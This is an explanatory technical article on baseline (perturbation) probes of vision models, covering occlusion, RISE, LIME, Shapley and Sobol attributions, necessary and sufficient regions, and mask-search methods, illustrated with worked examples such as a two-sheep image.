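# Baseline probes of vision models: finding what a model attends to by replacing parts of an image

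## What it means to replace part of an image and watch the model

A baseline probe is an experiment on a computer model that takes images as input. The experimenter replaces part of an image with stand-in content, such as a grey patch or a blur, runs the model again and compares the new output with the original one. If covering a dog's face greatly lowers an image classifier's score for "dog", the classifier's output depended on the face.

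Researchers run such probes because vision models learn their own rules from examples, and good accuracy does not reveal which rules they learned. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset where only the polar bear photographs contain snow. A classifier could get every polar bear right by detecting only the snow. Covering the bear, and then the snow, would show which one it relies on. The simplest probes need no access to the model's inner workings. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, mention carmakers, who have to check suppliers' networks without being able to see inside them.

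### Images, scores and masks

A digital image is an array of numbers. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A classifier is a function that takes this array and returns one number, called a logit, for each class. A final step usually turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The experimenter picks one output to watch, called the score, which is most often the probability or logit of a single class.

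A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into small squares, or patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image, for example, yields 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The model represents each patch by a vector, called a token, and the tokens exchange information layer by layer. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, also turn the image into tokens and feed them to a language model along with the question's tokens. For these models, the score is typically the probability of a particular answer.

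To specify which parts to replace, the experimenter uses a mask m: an array as high and wide as the image, with values from 0 to 1. The stand-in content is the baseline b. With x for the original image, the altered image x′ is

x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·b

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel and one mask value covers all three colours of a pixel. A mask value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 swaps it for the baseline, and anything in between blends the two.

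Take a grey image of only four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a uniform mid-grey baseline of 128:

| Pixel | x | m | b | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 200 | 1 | 128 | 200 |
| Top right | 180 | 1 | 128 | 180 |
| Bottom left | 40 | 0 | 128 | 128 |
| Bottom right | 60 | 0.5 | 128 | 0.5·60 + 0.5·128 = 94 |

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 for x and 0.35 for x′. Replacing the bottom row lowered the probability by 0.55, so that row evidently affected the score.

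The score can also rise, which suggests that the region was counting against the class. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, found that perturbing a box around a truck's back bumper raised the "truck" probability from 0.717 to 0.850. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, because the region may be irrelevant or the rest of the image may contain the same evidence.

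### The counterfactual question

Comparing the two scores is a way to find out what the output would have been without this region. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces this reasoning to the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill and his method of difference. If two cases are alike in every respect but one, and the effect occurs in only one of them, that difference is the cause or part of it. Psychologists call the everyday version a subtractive counterfactual, in which someone removes an event from a story, such as a detour on the drive home, and asks whether the crash would still have happened.

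Mill's condition is hard to meet in nature but fairly easy to meet here, because the experimenter can run the same network on two arrays that differ only in the masked region. But this tests what causes the model's output, which Covert and colleagues distinguish from causes in the world. The distinction matters in the polar bear case, because snow does not make an animal a bear but could well cause the classifier to output "polar bear".

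Most image models need a complete array, so the experimenter has to fill the removed region with something, and that filler is also image content. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch may act as evidence of grass and raise the probability of animals that often stand on it. A probe therefore compares the region with the baseline, and every result is relative to the baseline b that the experimenter chose.

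### Three choices behind every probe

Covert and colleagues went through 26 published explanation methods, for images and for other data, and showed that all of them rest on removing parts of the input. The methods differ in three choices:

| Choice | What it settles | Some options |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | What stands in for the missing part | Zeros; a blur; content from a generative model; an average over many possible fillers |
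| Behaviour | Which output the experimenter watches | The probability of one class; the model's error on one example; its error over a whole dataset |
| Summary | How the results of many runs become one explanation | The effect of removing each part alone; the average score while a part is visible; a small set of parts with a large effect |

Any option in one row can be combined with any option in the others. Covert and colleagues tested 80 combinations, 68 of them new. In the framework, two older methods, occlusion and RISE, differ only in how they summarize the results. Both set the removed parts to zero, and both examine the model's prediction. Occlusion covers one region at a time and records the drop in the score. RISE covers random parts of the image thousands of times and gives each pixel the average score over the runs in which it stayed visible.

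A summary is unavoidable because no one could test every possible mask or read all the results. Even if each of 196 patches is either fully kept or fully removed, there are 2^196 combinations, about 10^59.

What the probe finds also depends on which behaviour we measure. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a cow "ox". Tracking the probability of "ox" shows which regions led to the mistake, while tracking the error against the true label shows which regions moved the network towards the correct answer and which moved it away.

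The way a region is removed can determine in advance how important some regions appear. In one experiment, Covert and colleagues explained a network's output for a handwritten 4, drawn in light strokes on a black background of value 0. With zero as the baseline, replacing a black pixel changes nothing, so every black pixel gets an importance of exactly zero. Yet the blank gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, and most of the other methods they tried highlighted that gap.

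### Early experiments: hiding a part, showing a part

The best-known early probe of a deep network hid one part of the image at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face but not the ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top label became "tennis ball". They illustrated the method with three pictures, which are enough to show that this network's output could depend on the object, but not how often it did.

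Psychologists had already done something similar with people, but they hid nearly all of the image and let random parts show through. Gosselin and Schyns (2001), in *Bubbles*, introduced this technique to find out what visual information people use to categorise faces. In Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, 45 students viewed ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression, through a mid-grey mask with randomly placed, soft-edged holes called "bubbles". One group named the person, another judged the gender, and the third said whether the face was expressive. The experimenters adjusted the number of bubbles so that people were right 75% of the time. People needed an average of 33 bubbles for identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression.

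To make a map, Bonnar and colleagues calculated, for each spot on the face, the fraction of trials that were correct when that spot was visible. A spot that made no difference would score about 0.75, and a useful one would score higher. The mouth mattered for judging both identity and expression, while both eyes mattered for identity but hardly at all for expression.

They took a correct answer to mean that the visible parts had been sufficient for the task. That is too generous for a single trial, because the answer may be a lucky guess. In a two-way choice such as gender, if people either know or guess, a third of the correct answers are lucky when the success rate is 75%. The method therefore relies on the ratio over hundreds of trials. In a further check, more relevant to the later work on networks, Bonnar and colleagues ran the same procedure on a program that compared the visible fragments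 with stored pictures. Its maps agreed only partly with the human ones, so the maps depend on the observer as well as the image, and people do not always use the regions where the faces differ most.

### Necessary and sufficient regions

A region is necessary if the score falls when the baseline replaces it, and sufficient if the score stays high when the baseline replaces everything else. The mask in the formula is 0 inside the region and 1 outside when testing necessity, and the reverse when testing sufficiency. Fong and Vedaldi call the search for a small necessary region the "deletion game" and the search for a small sufficient region the "preservation game".

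The smallest region that is sufficient for a classification need not be the smallest region whose removal destroys it. Suppose a photograph shows two seals, and a classifier gives "seal" 0.95 if at least one is visible and 0.02 otherwise. Either seal is sufficient, so neither is necessary. If a classifier instead needs both a wheel and a windscreen to output "car", each part is necessary but not sufficient on its own. Dabkowski and Gal show a real photograph of the first kind. The smallest sufficient region contained little more than bits of one seal's face, including whiskers, and a person would have struggled to recognise it, but the classifier was still over 90% confident. The smallest region whose removal destroyed the classification was much larger, since it had to cover all the evidence for seals.

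How high is "high", and how far is a "fall"? Here the literature is less uniform than the shared vocabulary suggests. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives definitions that work for any model. Write f(x) for the original score, f_S(x) for the average score when the parts in a set S keep their values and random draws from some reference distribution replace the rest, and f_∅ for the average when random draws replace everything. Then, for a tolerance ε:

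- S is sufficient if f_S(x) lies within ε of f(x).
- S is necessary if the score with S replaced lies within ε of f_∅, so that what remains is worth no more than a blank.

*Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) starts from the top label instead. In its basic definitions, a set of pixels is necessary if masking it changes the label, and sufficient if it preserves the label on its own and no smaller subset of it does. If replacing a region lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.60, the region is necessary in the loose sense that the score drops, but not in Kelly and Chockler's sense, because the top label stays the same. It is necessary in the other strict sense, that the score falls to the level of a blank image, only if a blank image also scores around 0.60.

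The threshold matters at least as much for sufficiency. In an example from Kelly and Chockler, a network recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient pixels kept the label "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04. With a thousand classes, 0.04 can be the highest score, but those pixels hardly seem to account for the original output. Across three networks, their sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image, while sets that were both sufficient and necessary and also reproduced the original confidence took about 53%. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) avoids this problem by requiring more than 90% of the original score with the rest of the image blurred. Even so, one image often has several separate sets that meet this threshold.

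A sufficient region also may not stay sufficient when more of the original image is restored. In another of Kelly and Chockler's examples, the model produced the label "ladybug" from a small set of pixels and from the whole photograph, but produced the label for a young newt from the small set plus a few more original pixels. A claim of sufficiency therefore applies only to the masked image that the experimenter tested. The concept is still used, for example in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which builds on minimal sufficient pixel sets in medical images.

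### Two meanings of "attends to"

Saying that a model "attends to" the dog in a picture can mean that its output depends on the dog, so replacing the dog changes the score. A baseline probe measures this dependence. The phrase can also refer to the model's internals, such as large attention weights on the dog's patches in a transformer. These weights determine how much information each token takes in from other tokens, and anyone with access to the network can read them without replacing any part of the image.

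A model's attention weights can highlight one part of an image while its output depends more on another. A similar mismatch appeared before image models had attention weights. In one of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures, the strongest feature near the top of the network responded to the text on a car, while the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel.

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on pictures in which people had marked the evidence needed to answer a question. The deeper layers gave more attention to the marked patches than to the others, even when the model's answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports the same pattern for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on altered pictures, such as ones of three-legged animals. The model attended to the right details but often gave the wrong count. Neither result proves that the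 region the model attended to had no effect, because it may have shifted the probabilities towards the right answer, but not far enough.

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) looked at both meanings in small open models from 2023 and 2024. Over 3,090 examples, how concentrated the attention was on the image had almost no relation to whether the answer was correct, with correlations of 0.001 and −0.012 for two measures of concentration. Yet masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so the answers did depend on those patches. Comparing this with the drop from masking a random 30% would show how much of the loss comes from the choice of patches and how much from losing 30% of any picture.

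## From many masked images to one map

Masking 30% of an image's patches at once gives one number for the whole set, but an attribution map needs a number for each region. Several rules can derive these numbers from the results of masked runs. With the same network, photograph and baseline, one standard rule can score a region 0.2 while another scores it 0.6.

To compare the rules, let D be the set of all d regions in an image. For any set of regions S, let v(S) be the score when the regions in S keep their pixels and the baseline replaces the rest. The intact image scores v(D), and the image with every region replaced scores v(∅). Each rule uses values of v to compute one number a_i for each region i.

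Suppose a photograph shows two sheep, A and B, under a strip of sky, C. The model has one output for "sheep" and another for "flock". Either sheep alone is good evidence for "sheep", so A and B are largely redundant for that output, while "flock" requires both. The sky affects neither output.

| Visible sheep | "sheep" score | "flock" score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.7 | 0.1 |
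| B only | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

### One region at a time

Written as a formula, the drop that occlusion records is

a_i = v(D) − v(D without i)

Each animal gets a removal value of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for "sheep" and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for "flock", and the sky gets 0. The two animals' values sum to 0.4 for "sheep" and 1.6 for "flock", but their combined effect is 0.8 for either label, the difference between the full image's score and a blank's. More redundancy makes the shortfall for "sheep" worse. If the photograph had a third sheep and any two were enough for a score of 0.9, all three would get 0.

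The rule takes d + 1 runs, one for the intact image and one for each region. The regions are usually the positions of a sliding window. The experimenter chooses the window's size and its stride, which is how many pixels it moves between runs. A window of w pixels with stride s has (L − w)/s + 1 positions, rounded up, along a side of L pixels. Where windows overlap, the open-source library Captum gives each pixel the average drop over all the windows that covered it.

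One of the comparison methods in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) slides a 64 × 64 window across the image with a stride of 8. On a 224 × 224 image, that gives 21 × 21 = 441 positions. A stride of 1 would give 25,921. At stride 8, most pixels in the middle of the image lie under 64 windows, but a corner pixel lies under only one. The averaging also blurs the map, because a small decisive spot raises the value of pixels up to 63 pixels away.

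Window size can determine whether masking reveals redundancy. If the two sheep stand side by side, a window that covers both lowers the "sheep" score by 0.8, but no window of that size will produce the same drop if they stand at opposite ends of the picture, because it can't cover both.

The reverse procedure starts from a blank image and inserts one region alone:

a_i = v({i}) − v(∅)

This also takes d + 1 runs. Each animal now gets 0.6 for "sheep" and 0 for "flock", so the "flock" map would be empty even though the model is 90% confident. Under removal, A mattered four times as much to "flock" as to "sheep".

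### Averaging over random masks: RISE

Removal and insertion only use images that are almost complete or almost blank. RISE hides about half the image each time, in random combinations:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 × 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in intermediate values between cells and so gives the mask soft edges.
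3. Cut out a 224 × 224 piece at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, run the model and record the score.

After N masks, the value of pixel p (the average score while it was visible) is

a(p) = [1 / (N · E[M])] · Σ_k f(x_k) · M_k(p)

where f(x_k) is the score of the k-th masked image, M_k(p) is that mask's value at p, and E[M] is the average mask value, here 0.5. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two convolutional networks, which build up their outputs from small local filters. They chose coarse grids for two reasons. Switching pixels independently can produce large swings in the score from tiny changes, and it also creates far more possible masks to sample.

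The method works for any output that is a single number. In one photograph of several sheep, ResNet50 also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues also applied the method to a captioning model, using the probability of the next word as the score, and obtained separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

If each region in the example is one cell, B is visible half the time when A is visible, so A's value for "sheep" is (0.7 + 0.9)/2 = 0.8. The sky's value is the average over all four combinations of visible and hidden sheep, (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.6. For "flock", A gets 0.5 and the sky 0.3. Plain RISE therefore gives the sky a positive value even though it has no effect, because a region with no effect gets the average score under random masking. Only the differences within a RISE map are meaningful, so it is a mistake to read 0.6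 as "moderately important".

The cause, as Covert and colleagues point out, is that RISE ignores the runs in which a region was absent. Subtracting their average gives a quantity that game theorists call the Banzhaf value:

a_i = (mean score with i visible) − (mean score with i absent)

The sky now gets 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for "sheep" and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for "flock". This needs no extra runs, since the sample already contains both kinds of masked image.

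The offset also makes RISE noisier than necessary. With 4,000 masks, a cell is visible in 2,000 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The formula divides by the expected count instead of the actual one, so this chance variation alone moves the sky's value by around 0.01. That is harmless next to a gap of 0.2, but a real object may cover many cells, each with a small effect. Petsiuk and colleagues report background noise in some maps, especially when objects vary in size. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) describes a more extreme failure, in which RISE produces almost the same map for different images, and traces it to bias in the mask generation. Under the formula, this could happen when the score hardly changes from mask to mask, because the map then mostly records how often the random masks showed each pixel.

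### Fitting a line: LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, usually works with superpixels, irregular patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. A common algorithm for finding them, SLIC, starts from a set number of centres, assigns every pixel to the centre closest in colour and position, recomputes the centres and repeats until nothing changes. LIME then hides random sets of superpixels and approximates the score by a sum:

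v(S) ≈ w_0 + the sum of w_i over the visible superpixels i

It chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ_S π(S) · [w_0 + Σ_{i in S} w_i − v(S)]² + Ω(w)

π(S) sets how much each masked image counts in the fit, and Ω is a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero. The map gives every pixel in superpixel i the value w_i. LIME runs the model once for each sampled mask. Petsiuk and colleagues used 1,000 masks, the setting in LIME's published code.

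If all masks count equally and there is no penalty, A gets 0.4 for both "sheep" and "flock". The fitted sums are not very good in either case:

| Visible sheep | "sheep": actual | "sheep": fitted | "flock": actual | "flock": fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| One | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A sum is linear, so the second sheep adds exactly as much to it as the first. The problem is visible in the errors (one fitted probability is even negative), but the map does not show them.

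LIME's values can vary widely with the weighting π. Covert and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, LIME reproduces the removal values if π gives weight only to the intact image and images with one region missing. It reproduces the insertion values if π gives weight only to the blank and images with one region visible, and the Banzhaf values if π weights all masks equally. So A's LIME value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 for "sheep", and from 0 to 0.8 for "flock". Some weightings also give an irrelevant region a nonzero value. LIME is better thought of as a family of rules, and its maps can also change with the baseline colour.

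### Averaging over orders: Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed his rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. For images, the participants are regions. Start from a blank, restore the regions one by one in some order, and note how much the score rises when region i appears. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders. Equivalently,

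φ_i = (1/d) · Σ_{S without i} [v(S with i) − v(S)] / (d−1 choose |S|)

where |S| is the number of regions in S and (d−1 choose |S|) counts the sets of that size that leave out i.

For "sheep", A adds 0.6 if it comes before B and 0.2 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. For "flock", A adds 0 if it comes before B and 0.8 if it comes after, so its value is again 0.4. The sky's value is 0.

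This time the values add up, since 0.4 + 0.4 is the difference between the full image and the blank. Covert and colleagues list this property, called efficiency, along with several others. Regions with identical effects get identical values, a region that never changes the score gets 0, and a region's value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each score. The Shapley value is the only one that satisfies all of these properties. The Banzhaf value is the same here but generally lacks efficiency. If "flock" needed three sheep instead of two, each would have a Banzhaf value of 0.2, for a total of 0.6, while the three Shapley values would add up to 0.8.

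Averaging hides how much each step adds. The steps add 0.6 and 0.2 in one example and 0 and 0.8 in the other, but both pairs average 0.4, so the two maps are identical. A reader couldn't tell from the maps whether hiding one sheep would lower the score slightly or eliminate it.

Exact Shapley values need v for every subset, so 2^d runs. That is 8 for three regions, about 5.6 × 10^14 for a 7 × 7 grid, and hopeless for the 196 patches of a standard ViT. The usual approximation, KernelSHAP, is LIME with a particular weighting and no penalty:

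π(S) = (d − 1) / [(d choose |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

The formula gives infinite weight to the blank image and the full image, so in practice the fit must match both exactly. It also gives more weight to nearly blank and nearly complete images, where a single region's effect is easiest to see. With 196 patches, the masks that keep one patch have about 49 times the total weight of those that keep half.

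KernelSHAP still needs many runs. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) applies Shapley values to vision-language models, with both the question's tokens and the image's tokens as participants. It says an accurate estimate can take thousands of runs for a single question, which it considers impractical for models of that size.

### Splitting up the variance: Sobol indices

A different approach asks how much of the score's variation under random masking comes from each region. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, took it from engineering and physics, where Sobol indices show which inputs have the most influence on a simulation. With m_i for the mask value of region i, there are two indices:

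first-order index: S_i = Var(mean score given m_i) / Var(score)

total index: T_i = mean of Var(score given all mask values except m_i) / Var(score)

The first-order index measures what region i contributes on its own, averaged over everything else. The total index adds all the variation i produces in combination with other regions, so it can never be smaller.

Estimating T_i starts with two lists of N masks, P and Q. For each region i, a copy of P takes only i's mask values from Q, so each mask in the copy differs from its original in one region. The average squared difference between the scores of each mask and its original, divided by twice the variance, estimates T_i. The lists and copies require N(d + 2) runs. Fel and colleagues used an 11 × 11 grid and N = 32, for a total of 3,936 runs. Their masks can also fade a region partly towards the baseline, and they draw the masks from a sequence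 that covers the possibilities more evenly than independent random draws.

If each region in the example is fully visible or fully absent with equal probability, A has a first-order index of 0.44 and a total index of 0.56 for "sheep". For "flock", the indices are 0.33 and 0.67. The wider gap for "flock" shows that more of A's influence on it depends on what else is visible. In one of Fel and colleagues' pictures, the tips of a lynx's ears matter only when an eye is also visible.

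A gap between the two indices does not show whether regions are redundant or jointly required. If either sheep alone were enough for the full "sheep" score of 0.9, the "sheep" indices would be 0.33 and 0.67, the same as for "flock", which needs both. The indices also don't show direction, since a region that lowers the score can have as large an index as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues therefore offer a signed version that gives each index the sign of the occlusion result. The sign is correct wherever occlusion gets the direction right, but occlusion gives 0 for a fully redundant region and so provides no sign there.

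Sobol maps stabilize in fewer runs than RISE maps. On 500 ImageNet photographs, Fel and colleagues compared each method's maps from smaller numbers of runs with its map after 10,000. The rank correlation was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE after 1,000 runs, and 0.97 for Sobol and 0.73 for RISE after 7,000. The last 3,000 masks therefore still reorder much of the RISE map. This comparison doesn't test whether the maps are correct, because a method can converge quickly on misleading scores.

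### Telling redundancy from joint requirement

The table gives the results for A and the sky, along with the number of runs for an image with 49 regions.

| Rule | Runs | A, "sheep" | A, "flock" | Sky, "sheep" | Sky, "flock" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 50 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Insertion | 50 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| LIME, all masks equal | about 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
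| Shapley, exact | 2^49 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Sobol, total index | 1,632 (N = 32) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by running both removal and insertion, which would take 100 runs in all. A high insertion value with a low removal value suggests that something else in the image can substitute for the region. The opposite pattern suggests that the region has its effect only in combination with another. Neither pattern identifies the other region.

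Interaction values do, by giving a number to each pair. With everything else absent, the interaction of A and B is

I(A, B) = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅)

For "sheep" this is 0.9 − 0.7 − 0.7 + 0.1 = −0.4, because the two together are worth 0.4 less than the sum of their separate values. For "flock" it is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. A negative sign means the two are redundant, and a positive sign means they are required together. The Shapley values don't show this distinction.

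In an image with more than two regions, I(A, B) can depend on which other regions are visible, so the Shapley version averages it over the possible sets of visible regions. One common convention is to subtract half of each interaction from each of the two regions' Shapley values and report the interaction separately. This gives 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B and −0.4 for the pair for "sheep", and 0, 0 and 0.8 for "flock", with each set adding up to 0.8.

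*Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a tutorial for the shapiq software library, divides an image into nine patches, which allows 512 possible masks. It estimates the patches' Shapley values with 50 runs of the model and their pairwise interactions with another 50. The image is random noise, so the results don't show how vision transformers see, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The nine Shapley values, one of which is negative, add up to 0.037, the model's probability for its top class.

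Nine patches make 36 pairs, but the usual 196 make 19,110, too many to display in a heat map or for most people to read. Even pairs may not be enough. If a score depends on three regions being present together, the interaction between two of them is zero when the third is absent and large when it is present. Averaging over the two cases hides this, just as the Shapley value hid the difference between "sheep" and "flock".

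### Training a network to predict Shapley values

Shapley values take a lot of computation because the same kind of estimate is repeated for every image, so a second network can learn to produce them directly. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) built such a network for image classifiers, called ViT Shapley, in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*. They first fine-tuned the classifier to handle missing patches, then trained another ViT, the explainer, to output a value for every patch and every class in a single run.

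The training needs no examples of correct Shapley values. At each step, the procedure picks an image and a random mask, runs the fine-tuned classifier on the visible patches, and penalises the explainer by

[v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of its values for the patches in S]²

It draws the masks with KernelSHAP's weighting and forces each image's values to add up to v(D) − v(∅). The explainer that minimizes this penalty outputs the exact Shapley values. Covert, Kim and Lee also prove a bound for imperfect explainers: for 196 patches, the average error is at most about √(11.7 × e), where e is how far the explainer's penalty exceeds that of the exact values. The exact values still have a nonzero penalty, because a sum of per-patch values can't reproduce interactions between patches.

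On the ViTs tested, KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 runs per image to converge, and ViT Shapley was as accurate as KernelSHAP with about 120,000 runs. Its maps also did well when the experimenters removed patches in order of importance and tracked the average probability of the correct class, where lower is better. On X-rays of bones and joints, the result was 0.31 for ViT Shapley, 0.57 for RISE, 0.69 for removing single patches and 0.85 for a random order. This test used the same fine-tuned classifier that the explainer was trained to explain. ViT Shapley also led in a related test of accuracy that used a separately trained evaluator, so training on that classifier doesn't fully explain its lead.

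The explainer is fast, but a separate one has to be trained for each classifier. Its outputs are predictions with no guarantee for any particular image, and they describe the fine-tuned classifier, which may behave somewhat differently from the original. Later work tries to reduce the training needed for each classifier. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) uses arithmetic on the networks' weights to make an existing ViT output its own attribution map along with its prediction. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* trains a one-run explainer for vision-language models.

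### How much the regions and the mask edges matter

Published methods differ in their masks as well as their formulas. RISE uses thousands of soft-edged masks built on a grid, while LIME uses about a thousand masks built from superpixels. Petsiuk and colleagues found that RISE outperformed LIME and attributed this to LIME's superpixels, but their comparison also changed the formula, the mask edges and the number of masks, so it didn't isolate the effect of superpixels.

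Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, varied each part of the RISE procedure separately. They combined different regions, mask edges, sampling schemes and formulas into more than 300 procedures. They tested these on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, with three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), which took nearly a billion model runs. To score a map, they replaced pixels with the image's average colour in ten steps, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important. The score is the average class probability in the first series minus that in the second, in percentage points, so higher is better.

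The way of choosing masks made the largest difference. These are averages over the other settings, and "SHAP" stands for KernelSHAP's formula alone:

| Masks | Runs | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region removed | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One region visible | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random, half visible on average | 50 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 16.0 |
| Random, half visible on average | 400 | 24.1 | 22.3 | 22.9 |
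| Random, half visible on average | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 25.6 |
| Nearly full and nearly blank images first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 18.2 | 18.8 | 17.8 |

Given the same random masks and enough runs, LIME's formula does as well as RISE's. With only 50 runs, LIME's formula does far worse, probably because it has to fit 50 unknowns, one for each of the 49 regions plus a constant. Most of the improvement comes in the first 400 runs, and increasing the number to 4,000 or 8,000 adds less than three points.

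The last row is odd because KernelSHAP normally picks its masks in roughly that way, yet random masks were better even for SHAP. With 49 regions, 2,452 masks hide or show at most two, so a budget of 4,000 runs out among the masks that hide or show three, before reaching any that cover half the image. The scoring procedure passes through half-covered images as it goes from 0% to 100%, so some of the advantage of random masks may come from their similarity to the test.

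For regions and edges, Pihlgren and Främling compared the 7 × 7 grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels. They softened the mask edges either by RISE's bilinear enlargement or with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each mask value by a weighted average of its surroundings and, unlike the enlargement, works for irregular shapes. Soft masks also make it possible to give each pixel its own value:

a(p) = Σ_i a_i · h_i(p) / Σ_i h_i(p)

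where h_i(p) is how strongly the mask for region i covers pixel p. A pixel in the middle of a region gets nearly all its value from that region, and one near a border gets a blend.

| Regions and smoothing | One value per | LIME | SHAP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, bilinear | region | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
| Grid, bilinear | pixel | 16.5 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Grid, Gaussian | region | 15.0 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
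| Grid, Gaussian | pixel | 16.8 | 16.7 | 17.8 |
| SLIC, Gaussian | region | 17.4 | 17.5 | 18.0 |
| SLIC, Gaussian | pixel | 18.2 | 18.3 | 18.8 |

The type of smoothing hardly matters. With Gaussian edges, superpixels add 2.2 to 2.9 points over the grid when each region has one value, and 1.0 to 1.6 when each pixel has its own. Blending values by pixel adds about two points on the grid but only 0.8 with superpixels, which already follow the outlines of objects. Formulas in the same row differ by 0.6 to 1.4 points. These averages support the paper's main claim, that segmentation and smoothing matter more than the method, but not by a wide margin. The choice of masks matters more than any of these.

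Superpixels did better than the grid, which also counts against Petsiuk and colleagues' explanation for LIME's weaker maps. This doesn't quite refute their explanation, because all the superpixel masks in this experiment had soft edges, and LIME's usually have hard ones.

Differences in implementation may explain other disagreements too. In a similar test on ResNet50, where lower scores are better, Petsiuk and colleagues' 64-pixel occlusion window scored 0.142, not far behind RISE at 0.108. Fel and colleagues' occlusion maps for ResNet50V2 scored 0.350, against 0.127 for RISE and 0.235 for removing pixels at random. The networks and test images differed, so window size is only one possible cause, but papers evidently use "occlusion" for procedures of very different quality.

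Pihlgren and Främling's three networks were all convolutional. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods, including occlusion, RISE and LIME, on eight networks, from convolutional ones to several kinds of transformer. They found that rankings of the methods on convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to other architectures. The gains from superpixels and soft edges may differ on a ViT, whose square patches already divide the image into a grid.

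## Searching for the smallest region that matters

The rules in the previous section assign numbers to regions that the experimenter chose beforehand. Other methods search for a region by adjusting the mask until a small part of the image has a large effect on the score.

### Score, size, smoothness and shifts

Fong and Vedaldi search for the smallest removal that destroys a class probability. Their method minimises

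E[f(x′)] + λ₁ · Σ_u (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ · Σ_u |∇m(u)|³

where f(x′) is the class probability for the masked image, u runs over the cells of the mask, and ∇m(u) stands for the differences between neighbouring cells. E is an average over small random shifts of the image.

The first term pushes the probability down. By itself it would often favour removing the whole image, so the second term adds a penalty for each cell removed. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and a mask of 28 × 28 cells, the penalty for removing everything is 0.078, and removing one more cell lowers the total only if the probability falls by more than 0.0001.

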